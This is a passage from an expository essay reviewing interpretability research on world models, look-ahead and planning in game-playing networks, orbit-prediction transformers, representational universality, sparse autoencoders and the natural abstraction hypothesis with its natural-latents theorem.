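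A network can also have a world model without always needing it. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often identifies the legal moves in a layer before the one that completes its internal board. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Yet when the researchers edited the internal board in late positions, the predicted moves still changed correctly, with 0.112 mistakes per position. The network seems to use a shortcut and the board at the same time.

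A list of local rules may also have a short description. All 1,036 patterns follow from the rule for a legal move. A line from a corner, for example, can run in three directions and trap one to six discs, which makes 18 patterns. A few lines of code could print the rest. A commenter on the report pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would look like a mass of unrelated local checks if a computer ran them all at once. Others doubted that a transformer of this size could do much better. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives them some support. It found that a linear probe could read the board even from a network with one layer, which is too few for a step-by-step method.

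This defence works well for the neurons that recognise legal moves, because the patterns are exact. It works less well for the rule about A4, which only roughly predicts who owns a disc. No rule of Othello implies it, and the network needs other approximate rules to correct that rule's errors.

### Looking ahead in chess

Planning in a game requires representing possible future positions. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network has 15 layers and chooses a move in a single pass, yet achieves a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess. It might do this by recognising promising patterns, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once, or by working out what will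 happen next.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They removed the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those Leela itself got wrong, which left 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should have some representation of the rook's move when it chooses the knight's move.

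To look for it, they changed each puzzle slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, in a way that mattered to Leela but not to the weaker network. They then ran the original puzzle, replacing the activity on one square at one layer with the activity from the altered version. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the right move enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Leaving aside the altered square and the one where the first move lands, replacing the activity on the most important other square would on average have lowered it only to about 37 per cent.

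Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. For a single position, about 1.5 million numbers in the attention heads control how information moves between squares. Setting just one of them to zero would cut a 50 per cent probability for the correct move to 18 per cent or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook, and blocking the ones that match the piece on the third move also had a large effect in most puzzles. A probe could predict the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

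These experiments show that Leela uses information about future moves in difficult positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary ones, because the selection favoured puzzles that need look-ahead. The selection also favoured sacrifices, in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Sacrifices made up 83 per cent of the final puzzles, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares several.

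Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela considers several lines of play and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this behaviour varied greatly from one position to another. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles whose solution the network seems to find and then "forget". It attributes these failures to learned preferences for certain moves, which override the look-ahead. Leela therefore seems to combine a general method with learned preferences, and neither alone would explain its moves.

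### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small grid onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned to play from rewards alone. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, but they did give it three rounds of internal computation before each move, without specifying what it should compute.

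Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would keep track, for each square, of the direction from which it will next step there and the direction in which it will next push a box away. They trained small linear probes to read these directions from the agent's activity, and the probes did much better than probes that saw only the board. When drawn as arrows, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. The agent extended the routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and worked on several at once. In some puzzles it appeared to abandon a short route that was blocked and replace it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made it wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate.

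They also tried to change the agent's plans. They built 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally took the short route. They then added directions learned by the probes to the agent's activations, to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. For comparison, they did the same with random directions of similar size. The table gives the percentage of puzzles the agent solved by the long route.

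| Layer changed | Walking route, probe directions | Walking route, random directions | Box route, probe directions | Box route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 34 | 56 | 32 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 73 | 31 |
| 3 | 99 | 28 | 81 | 4 |

Results with random directions varied widely, but the probe directions did much better in nearly every case. The agent also began to form plans at about the same point in training when it began to solve more puzzles with extra time, as one would expect if it uses that time to plan.

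The procedure resembles a textbook method that searches from both ends of a problem, which is fairly good evidence that training can produce a short, general algorithm that nobody programmed. However, the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mostly from individual examples. The agent's internal activity is also laid out as a grid matching the board, which makes it easy to store a plan as arrows on squares. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a network of another design, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

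### Predicting orbits without a law of gravitation

Johannes Kepler could predict orbits very accurately because he had discovered that each planet moves in an ellipse, but he did not know why. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses. It says that the force between two bodies is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

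Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has made the same step from Kepler to Newton. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of planetary positions. When it predicted positions one step ahead in new systems, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet stays where it is.

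Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned by training it further on a few examples of a new task and observing how it generalised, without looking at its activity. Any learner has to go beyond its examples somehow, and they argue that the way it does so reveals which solutions it favours. If the network had learned to represent orbits in terms of masses, positions and velocities, it should easily learn any simple quantity that depends on them. But it often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

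Vafa and colleagues then trained the network to predict forces. Given 1 per cent of the true forces along the orbits of our solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. After training it on thousands of simulated systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples, and three of the formulas left out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. They concluded that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of one compact law.

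They got a related result with Othello. Their networks' top predictions were almost always legal moves. When the researchers trained one network to reproduce the whole board, its reconstruction often had some discs wrong but exactly the right set of legal moves. The network had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, and this incomplete knowledge also helped with another task. After further training to identify which player has more discs, a transformer that had learned to predict moves was right 96 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for one that had started from random weights.

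### What the orbits can and cannot show

A network must know a good deal about the board to predict legal moves in Othello, but it can predict these orbits without a force law. The simulations left out the pull of the planets on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse, and a network that had learned Kepler's method could not have improved its predictions by learning Newton's law. Kepler's method is also compact, so a failure to find Newton's law is weak evidence that the network predicted positions with a bag of heuristics.

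The missing pull also means that a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit in these simulations, so the network could not work out the mass from the path, even though the force depends on the mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by supplying two known forces from each test system, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and again found no sensible law. These checks make the result more convincing, but their comparison method still had an advantage, because it didn't need to extract the state from a list of coordinates.

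The five formulas are also less striking than they look. They came from different samples of one network's predictions, and the network computes a single function. They show that no simple formula fits that function well, but not that the network has a separate law for each sample. Merely noisy predictions could have produced the same result.

*From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 reply to Vafa and colleagues, argues that a few general constraints can lead a transformer to the right law. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and a standard transformer has to learn from the data which bins are next to each other. The first constraint therefore encourages the network to treat nearby positions alike. A second makes its predictions more robust. A third directs it to the recent past, so that it estimates the force from the last two positions and calculates the next position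 from that. Without this constraint, the network estimates an ellipse from all the past positions and continues it, as Kepler would.

If this result holds up, the law a network learns depends on features of its training that people can state briefly, which supports the hope for a compact theory of learning. But the researchers already knew Newton's law when they chose the constraints. Choosing the right ones would be much harder in a subject whose laws nobody knows.

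### Larger models

Vafa and colleagues call their orbit network a foundation model. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to the term because it usually refers to large models trained on very varied data. A language model's training data also includes descriptions of Newton's law and many worked problems about forces, so its training encourages it to learn the law in a way that the orbit network's training did not.

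They did run a small test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times, with an "outcome" for ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The outcomes were the sizes of the force, but the prompt did not say so. In the sample prompt, the outcome is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01), with the sun at the origin. The squared distance from the sun is about 728, and multiplying it by the outcome gives 0.0212. Under the inverse-square law, this product is the same at every position. At the planet's last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657, so the law predicts an outcome of 0.0212 / 657, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Someone who recognised the law could therefore fill in all the blanks from a single example.

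Most of the models' predictions were poor, which suggests that a model that can state a law won't necessarily use it when nobody mentions that it applies. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the models had no further training on the task. They are also much weaker than the best models of 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what current systems can do.

The small networks are better evidence about what training can produce than about what it usually produces. The Othello, chess and Sokoban experiments show that gradient descent can produce an internal board, look-ahead and something close to a search algorithm without anyone building them in. Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly and that their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models. The Othello network may be unusual in the opposite way, because its 25 million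 weights, for a game with a one-sentence rule, leave room for thousands of special cases. The 2024 report suggests that a smaller network might have to find a more compact solution. A language model is much larger but has far more to learn, so it may be under more pressure to reuse the same mechanism for many tasks.

Researchers can't simply repeat these experiments on language models because the experiments, like those on arithmetic, depended on knowing in advance what to look for. A short program can compute the true board after any list of Othello moves, but nobody can yet write down the state that a probe should detect when a language model judges whether an argument is sound.

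## Whether different networks learn the same representations

Researchers can compare networks even when they don't know what to look for inside them. If networks of different designs learn the same internal patterns, a theory might describe what they have in common. Universality is the claim that different networks trained on similar data learn similar representations and circuits. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on networks that recognise images, proposed it as one of three "speculative claims". The essay reported neurons that respond to curves, and others that respond to a border between a blurred area and a detailed one, in several networks of different designs. Both kinds of neuron appeared whether the networks were trained on photographs of places or on a more general set of photographs.

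Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. They warned that two neurons can respond to many of the same photographs and still detect different things, as a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would. A proper test would also have to show that the same pattern of weights builds the detector in each network. They thought that researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" if universality held in its strongest form, but would have to study a few important models one by one if it were mostly false.

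Simon and colleagues count universality among their evidence for a mechanics of learning. They argue that behaviour common to many systems should depend mainly on what those systems share, and should therefore be simpler to describe than any one of them. Pendulums of brass, wood and stone, for example, take the same time to swing if they have the same length, so a theory of their timing can ignore the material.

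### One family of solutions

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda tested universality on tasks small enough for them to work out what each network was doing. *A Toy Model of Universality* covers addition on a clock face and several related operations, such as combining rearrangements. For example, five books on a shelf can stand in 120 orders. Given two rearrangements, such as swapping the first two books and then moving the last one to the front, the network has to output the single rearrangement that has the same result.

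The networks learned to give each rearrangement a matrix, which is a square grid of numbers. Multiplying the matrices of two rearrangements gives the matrix of their combination, and the network picks the answer whose matrix matches the product. Mathematicians know all the basic sets of matrices that work this way. The simplest useful set for the five books has one number per rearrangement, which is 1 if an even number of swaps produces it and −1 if an odd number does. Two odd rearrangements combine into an even one, just as −1 × −1 = 1. The sign of the product narrows the answer to 60 of the 120 possibilities, and larger matrices can identify the right one. The Clock algorithm also uses this method, because a 2 × 2 matrix can represent a rotation.

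Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found this method in networks of two designs on seven operations, but which sets of matrices the networks learned, and how many, varied with the random starting weights. Over 50 starts on the five-book task, the networks most often combined the single-number set with a particular set of 4 × 4 matrices. Some learned 5 × 5 matrices, and none learned the 6 × 6 set. Smaller matrices were more common, but matrix size alone did not determine which sets the networks learned. They tended not to learn another 4 × 4 set, though it would have performed better with weights of the same overall size.

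The three researchers describe their result as evidence for weak universality, in which networks follow common principles but carry them out in somewhat arbitrary ways. It counts against strong universality, in which every network would have the same features and circuits. The result is a partial success for a compact theory, because a page of mathematics describes the whole family of solutions, but nobody can yet use it to predict which solutions a given network will learn.

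### Measuring similarity

Researchers can't decode large networks this completely, so they usually compare representations without interpreting them. A network represents a picture or a sentence as a list of numbers, which researchers can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Two networks may use lists of different lengths, and numbers in the same position may mean different things. But researchers can still check whether inputs that lie close together in one network's space also lie close together in the other's.

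Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared vision networks with language models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours according to a vision network and its caption's nearest neighbours according to a language model. They then counted how many pictures in the first group had their captions in the second. If each group has ten members and three match, the score is 0.3. The average score over all the pictures measures the alignment of the two networks. Perfect agreement scores 1, and with ten neighbours and about 1,000 pictures, two unrelated representations would score about 0.01.

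Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the things it represented as similar matched those that vision networks represented as similar. They also compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on many tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. They suggest that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they call the platonic representation, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things on a cave wall.

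Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why different networks might learn the same representations. Training on more tasks leaves a network with fewer options, because fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten. A larger network is more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. Finally, networks tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger networks.

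They also worked out what networks would converge on in an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together or come from unrelated moments. With enough data and good training, the similarity between such a network's representations of a and b becomes

similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a) is the probability of meeting a, and P(a, b) is the probability of meeting both together. Suppose that beaches and gulls each appear in 1 scene out of 100. If they had nothing to do with each other, they would appear together in 1 scene out of 10,000. If they actually do so in 1 out of 500, the ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3. In the idealised world, every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, so pictures and words have the same frequencies, and a vision network and a language model would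 arrive at the same similarities.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects to the wider claim on philosophical grounds, arguing that a statistical model of reality is not itself a representation, so it isn't something representations could converge on. The formula partly answers this, because it gives definite numbers for the similarities to approach. But it holds only in the idealised world, and real pictures and captions leave different things out. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can easily express a belief in free speech. Longer and more detailed captions raised the alignment, as one would expect if missing information were part of the problem.

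The highest score between vision and language was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, though this is far above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

### Agreement by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures of similarity rise with network size even when the representations have nothing in common. One reason is that larger networks represent each item with a longer list of numbers. Longer lists produce more accidental agreement in centred kernel alignment, a popular measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. For two unrelated sets of random numbers, with n items and d numbers per item, the measure gives roughly d/(n + d), which is about 0.5 when n and d are both 1,024.

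Larger networks also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of 12 layers allow 144 comparisons, and two of 48 layers allow 2,304, so the larger pair has far more chances to match by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the data, so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeating the entire comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They noted the threshold that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded and rescaled the real score:

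corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Any score below the threshold became zero. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a score of 0.6 shrinks to 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they saw no systematic rise in the scores as the models grew. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed at about 0.85. Better language models therefore still matched the vision networks more closely on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are.

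Gröger and colleagues describe this as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis. They call their version Aristotelian because Aristotle, Plato's student, wrote about relations between things. It is a considerably weaker claim, because networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours, but networks can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the main measure that Huh and colleagues used depends only on which items are neighbours, whereas Huh and colleagues' formula implies that the distances should agree too. The main evidence from Huh and colleagues therefore did not fully test their theory.

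The agreement may not be limited to close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares the shortest set of links that joins all the items in each model. Larger models agreed more on which items were linked, but the trend was weaker when the links also had to be closely similar in length. So far, the models seem to converge on how items are arranged, with the least support for convergence on the exact numbers that a formula might predict.

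### Translation without a dictionary

Networks that do the same job may resemble each other much more closely. Search engines use embedding models, which turn each passage of text into one list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate one model's lists into another's without any examples of the same passage encoded by both. This is like aligning two maps without place names by comparing their coastlines.

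Jha and colleagues trained their translator on a million passages for one model and a million different passages for the other. They trained a second network to distinguish translated lists from real ones, and trained the translator to make the two hard to tell apart. They also trained it so that translating a list into the other model's form and back returned the original, and so that similar passages stayed similar after translation. To test the translator, they translated the list for a new passage and checked whether the closest real list in the other model belonged to the same passage. The table gives the percentage of passages for which it did, for four of the 20 pairings they tried.

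| From and to | Web questions and answers, untranslated | Web questions and answers | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to Granite | 0 | 99 | 98 | 51 |
| Granite to GTE | 0 | 95 | 95 | 8 |
| GTR to E5 | 0 | 84 | 53 | 1 |
| GTE to Stella | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The 99 per cent is impressive because GTR and Granite come from different families of network. Their numbers are not interchangeable, yet the two models arrange ordinary text so similarly that a program can find the correspondence by itself. The last row is less informative, because GTE and Stella belong to the same family and matched perfectly before any translation. Jha and colleagues also measured how closely the translated lists point in the same direction as the right ones, and their best result was 0.96 out of 1. But a simpler method that almost never found the right passage still reached about 0.70 on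 this measure, so the matching test is the better guide.

The poor results on medical records could mean that the models arrange specialised text differently, or that the translator, trained only on web questions and answers, had not learned to translate such text. Training was also unreliable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. Still, their result shows that the models have much more in common than a few shared neighbours. This does not contradict Gröger and colleagues, who compared image networks with text networks, because all the models in the table learned from text for the same purpose.

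### Two inventories of one network

So far these comparisons have treated a representation as a whole, and many researchers would like to compare its parts. Single neurons are often unsuitable. Olah and colleagues found one that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. They suggested that networks spread each feature over many neurons in order to fit in more features than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of patterns from a large dictionary:

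x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activity at one moment, each d is a pattern in the dictionary, and each a is the strength of that pattern, which is zero for all but a few. The autoencoder learns the dictionary as it is trained to reproduce x accurately from a few patterns. Researchers then read the passages in which a pattern is strong and guess its meaning. One pattern might respond to percentage signs. Many researchers hoped such a dictionary would list every feature a model uses, so they could check the model for dangerous ones.

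Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. They paired each pattern in one autoencoder's dictionary with its best counterpart in the other's and counted the pairs that closely matched. In a small language model 42 per cent matched, and in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 patterns, 30 per cent did. When they trained nine autoencoders on the small model, about 35 per cent of the patterns in each dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

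Many of the unmatched patterns had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and an older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the newer type used for the main results. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down a network's activity but shouldn't be mistaken for a complete list of the features the network uses.

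Their result is little evidence about whether different networks resemble each other, because both autoencoders were trained on the same network. But it makes universality harder to test. If two autoencoders find mostly different features in one network, then finding different features in two networks doesn't show that the networks themselves differ.

The disagreement may be less serious than the percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the patterns that recur between runs account for most of the useful effect, while each of the others has little effect and mostly responds to rare details of wording. They also found that unstable patterns can be different descriptions of the same structure. If one surveyor measures a field along north and east, and another measures it along north-east and north-west, their coordinates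 will differ even though the field is the same. A circle of numbers, like the ones networks use for addition, also has no natural pair of axes, so two autoencoders could easily divide it in different ways.

### The same picture from two different networks

In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that behave almost identically but were made in different ways. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where each picture is the output of a small network and visitors bred new pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The others were trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing one weight could open or close the mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, changing a weight usually distorted the skull in ways that made no sense for a face.

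They call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one fact, such as the symmetry of a face, separately in several places, and entangled because single parts influence several unrelated things, so changing one also changes the others. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have the same flaw, which may limit their ability to generalise and keep learning.

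The experiment provides little evidence about large models, because training a network to copy one picture doesn't push it to learn that faces are symmetrical. Training it to draw millions of faces would, and Huh and colleagues describe this kind of pressure from many tasks. The experiment does show directly that two networks can produce nearly the same output from very differently organised parts.

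### From shared to compact

Suppose that large networks do turn out to share a representation. Whether it has a compact description is a further question. Let W be the weights of any one of the networks and S the part they share, and suppose a short program can extract S from W. Then, with K for description length,

K(S) ≤ K(W) + c

where c is the length of the program. The shared part can't be much more complex than the simplest of the networks, but it might be almost as complex. If a thousand people memorise the Manhattan phone book, their brains differ in countless ways, and what their memories share is the phone book.

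Pendulums of brass, wood and stone have little in common except their length and the pull of gravity, so their shared behavior suggests a simple law. Language models have much more in common, since their developers train them on a lot of the same text. They could all contain the same tangle of facts and heuristics because it is in the data. Simon and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think shared representations may ultimately come from structure in the data, so researchers who study networks may end up studying the data. In that case, universality leaves open whether a compact theory exists, and the answer depends on how compactly the world can be described.

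The formula for the platonic representation fits on one line, but using it requires knowing how often every pair of things occurs together. The 30,000 object categories that Lillicrap and Kording mention form about 450 million pairs. Huh and colleagues suggest that the shared representation might be relatively simple, because they assume that the fundamental laws of nature are simple. But nobody can work out from the laws of physics how often balloons appear with clowns. The table of pairs surely has regularities that would shorten it, and perhaps the structure of the world leads learners to certain concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis holds. The convergence of networks, though, is not evidence of how short the table could become.

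Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence, and only the tendency towards simple solutions would directly make a shared representation simple. Having to solve many tasks reduces the number of possible representations, but the few that remain could still need very long descriptions.

Agreement between networks with little in common would be the best evidence for a compact theory, because it could not be explained if intelligence were just a long list of unrelated details, like a phone book. So far, agreement looks strongest between networks that have the most in common. Jha and colleagues could match the representations of different text models almost perfectly, while vision and language networks share fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours. The two results use different measures, so the comparison is rough. Vision and language networks are also not fully independent,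 because researchers share design preferences and often aim for systems that perform like people, as Huh and colleagues point out.

Similar representations do not imply similar computation. Clock and Pizza networks both place numbers on circles but add them differently. A short program that replays an Othello game and a network that uses many local rules can both represent the correct board. *A Toy Model of Universality* also cautions that networks may learn similar features in different ways.

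A more demanding test connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple adjustable layer, then checks whether the combination still works. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi did this with a network trained on the general ImageNet collection and one trained on photographs of places. The combined network performed well, which shows that the second network can use what the first one supplies. Nearest neighbours alone don't show this. The two sets of early layers may still work differently. Lenc and Vedaldi also found early layers easier to exchange than later ones, so the agreement was strongest where vision networks detect edges and weakest where their processing is more abstract.

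## The natural abstraction hypothesis

If networks with little in common do learn similar representations, one possible reason is that the structure of the world makes certain summaries more useful than others. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis, and in 2021 he began a project to test it. In his sense, an abstraction is a summary that drops most of the detail of a thing and keeps what helps to predict other things. A gear contains a huge number of vibrating atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only one number, the angle through which the gear has turned. Wentworth expects very different minds that deal with gears to arrive at that number.

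The hypothesis combines three claims. The first is that most physical systems have short summaries that contain everything about them that matters far away. The second is that a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same summaries. The third is that these include the concepts people use every day, such as trees and cars. The first claim could be true without the second if each kind of mind used a different selection of summaries, and the second could be true without the third if AI systems shared a set of concepts that people lack. Wentworth hoped to support the second claim partly with theorems, but he considered the other two matters for experiment.

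Physics gives some reason to believe that short summaries exist. When balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, a tiny error in the direction of one ball grows with every collision. After a while, old measurements of the balls' positions no longer help predict where the balls are. We can still predict the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box, because these stay the same. Noise similarly wipes out details over distance. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is heading, but it can't predict any effect from the movement of each of the cat's hairs.

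In a long 2023 critique of the hypothesis, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner pointed out that minds may not share concepts even if short summaries exist. A mind could keep track of a gear's speed times its temperature, or its speed squared times its temperature, and so on without end. Minds would share concepts only if nearly all of them settled on the same few quantities.

### Two conditions

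Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn the idea of a good summary into mathematics. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system and Λ (the Greek capital lambda) a latent variable. It is a natural latent if

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first line is the condition Wentworth and Lorell call mediation, which means that once you know Λ, learning about one part gives you no further information about the other. The second line is redundancy, which means that you can work out Λ from either part alone, using the rule f₁ or f₂. Their standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature. A thermometer gives the same reading in any region, and once you know that reading, learning how the molecules move in one region gives you no further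 information about the molecules in a distant region.

Real cases usually meet the conditions only approximately. Suppose a coin lands heads with some unknown probability, its bias, and someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000. Each batch gives an estimate of the bias with a standard error of at most about 1.6 percentage points, √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000). If the first batch contains 620 heads, the second will probably contain between about 580 and 660. But someone who knows that the bias is exactly 60 per cent will expect about 600 heads in the second batch whatever happened in the first. So the bias meets the mediation condition exactly, and nearly meets the redundancy condition because either batch gives a good estimate of it.

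Strictly, redundancy requires the exact value, not just a good estimate. Wentworth and Lorell therefore also consider a cruder fact, whether heads or tails came up more often. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two batches have different majorities less than 2 per cent of the time. Wentworth and Lorell measure the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single fair toss. Someone who has seen one batch is uncertain about the other's majority by an average of 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins with a bias close to 50 per cent. However, knowing the majority does not make the batches independent. Someone who knows only that heads won the first batch would still learn a great deal about the second from hearing that heads won by 620 to 380. Rounding the bias more finely brings the batches closer to independence but makes them more likely to give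 different values.

Wentworth and Lorell first worked with a looser definition, which required the parts to give the same information about the latent but not to determine it. The online version of *Natural Latents* explains that this definition covered more realistic cases, but its guarantees were weaker and all carried an awkward caveat.

### A system without a natural latent

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen, and two witnesses each report the result correctly nine times out of ten, with independent errors. Their reports agree 82 per cent of the time. The true result explains this agreement completely, since someone who knows it learns nothing about one report from the other. But neither report determines the true result.

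No other variable does better. Every combination of reports sometimes occurs, including heads from one witness and tails from the other, so a variable that one could always read correctly from either report would need the same value for heads and tails. It would therefore carry no information and could not explain why the reports tend to agree.

If 1,000 witnesses are split into two groups of 500, the majority in either group will almost certainly be right, so the true result is a very good natural latent of the two groups. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* recommends the same grouping for rolls of a biased die, because a single roll reveals little about the bias and 500 rolls reveal a lot. Whether a system has a natural latent therefore depends on how one divides it.

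### Translating between minds

The main theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's paper relates two latents of one system. If the parts of the system are independent given Λ, and Λ′ can be read from each part alone, then Λ determines Λ′. For example, let Λ′ be the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which is visible in every small patch of its frame. Suppose that knowing Λ left a probability p that the bicycle is red and 1 − p that it is blue. Each patch shows the colour, and the patches are independent given Λ, so two patches would show different colours with probability 2p(1 − p). But two patches of the same bicycle never differ in colour, so p must be 0 or 1, and Λ determines the colour.

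A natural latent is therefore the smallest variable that makes the parts independent, because every other variable that does so contains all the information in the latent. It is also the largest variable that one can read from each part. When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors remain bounded. In the two-batch example, the theorem implies that the bias determines the majority to within twice 0.058 bits, or about 0.12 bits.

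Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to two reasoners, Alice and Bob, whose models of the world may look nothing alike. They make three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of the world.
- They agree on how to divide the world into those parts.
- Each of them has a latent that makes the parts independent.

If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, so anything Alice says about her latent can be translated into Bob's terms. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

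The paper also proves that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee, and the example of the two witnesses shows why. Alice might explain their reports by the hidden coin. Bob might think that the first witness says heads or tails at random and that the second repeats it 82 per cent of the time. Alice and Bob expect the same reports, so no number of further reports could show which of them is right. Bob's latent is the first report, which trivially makes the two reports independent but doesn't determine Alice's hidden coin. Philosophers have long worried that people could agree on every prediction and still have incompatible concepts, and the theorem identifies conditions under which that can't happen.

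Those conditions are demanding. The theorem allows for some error in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, and a person and an AI system will often predict different things. It also concerns only one pair of reasoners at a time and doesn't establish that minds will look for natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuitive argument for that. They suggest that a system with little storage would do well to keep the smallest variable sufficient for its predictions, and that a system that must cope with missing inputs would do well to track information it can get from many places.

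### The critique of 2023

When Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote their critique, the theory consisted mainly of results about what information about a system survives at infinite distance. They objected that most useful concepts apply at moderate distances. For example, the speed of a gear matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and admitted that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem answers the objection well because it does not use an infinite limit and it quantifies its errors.

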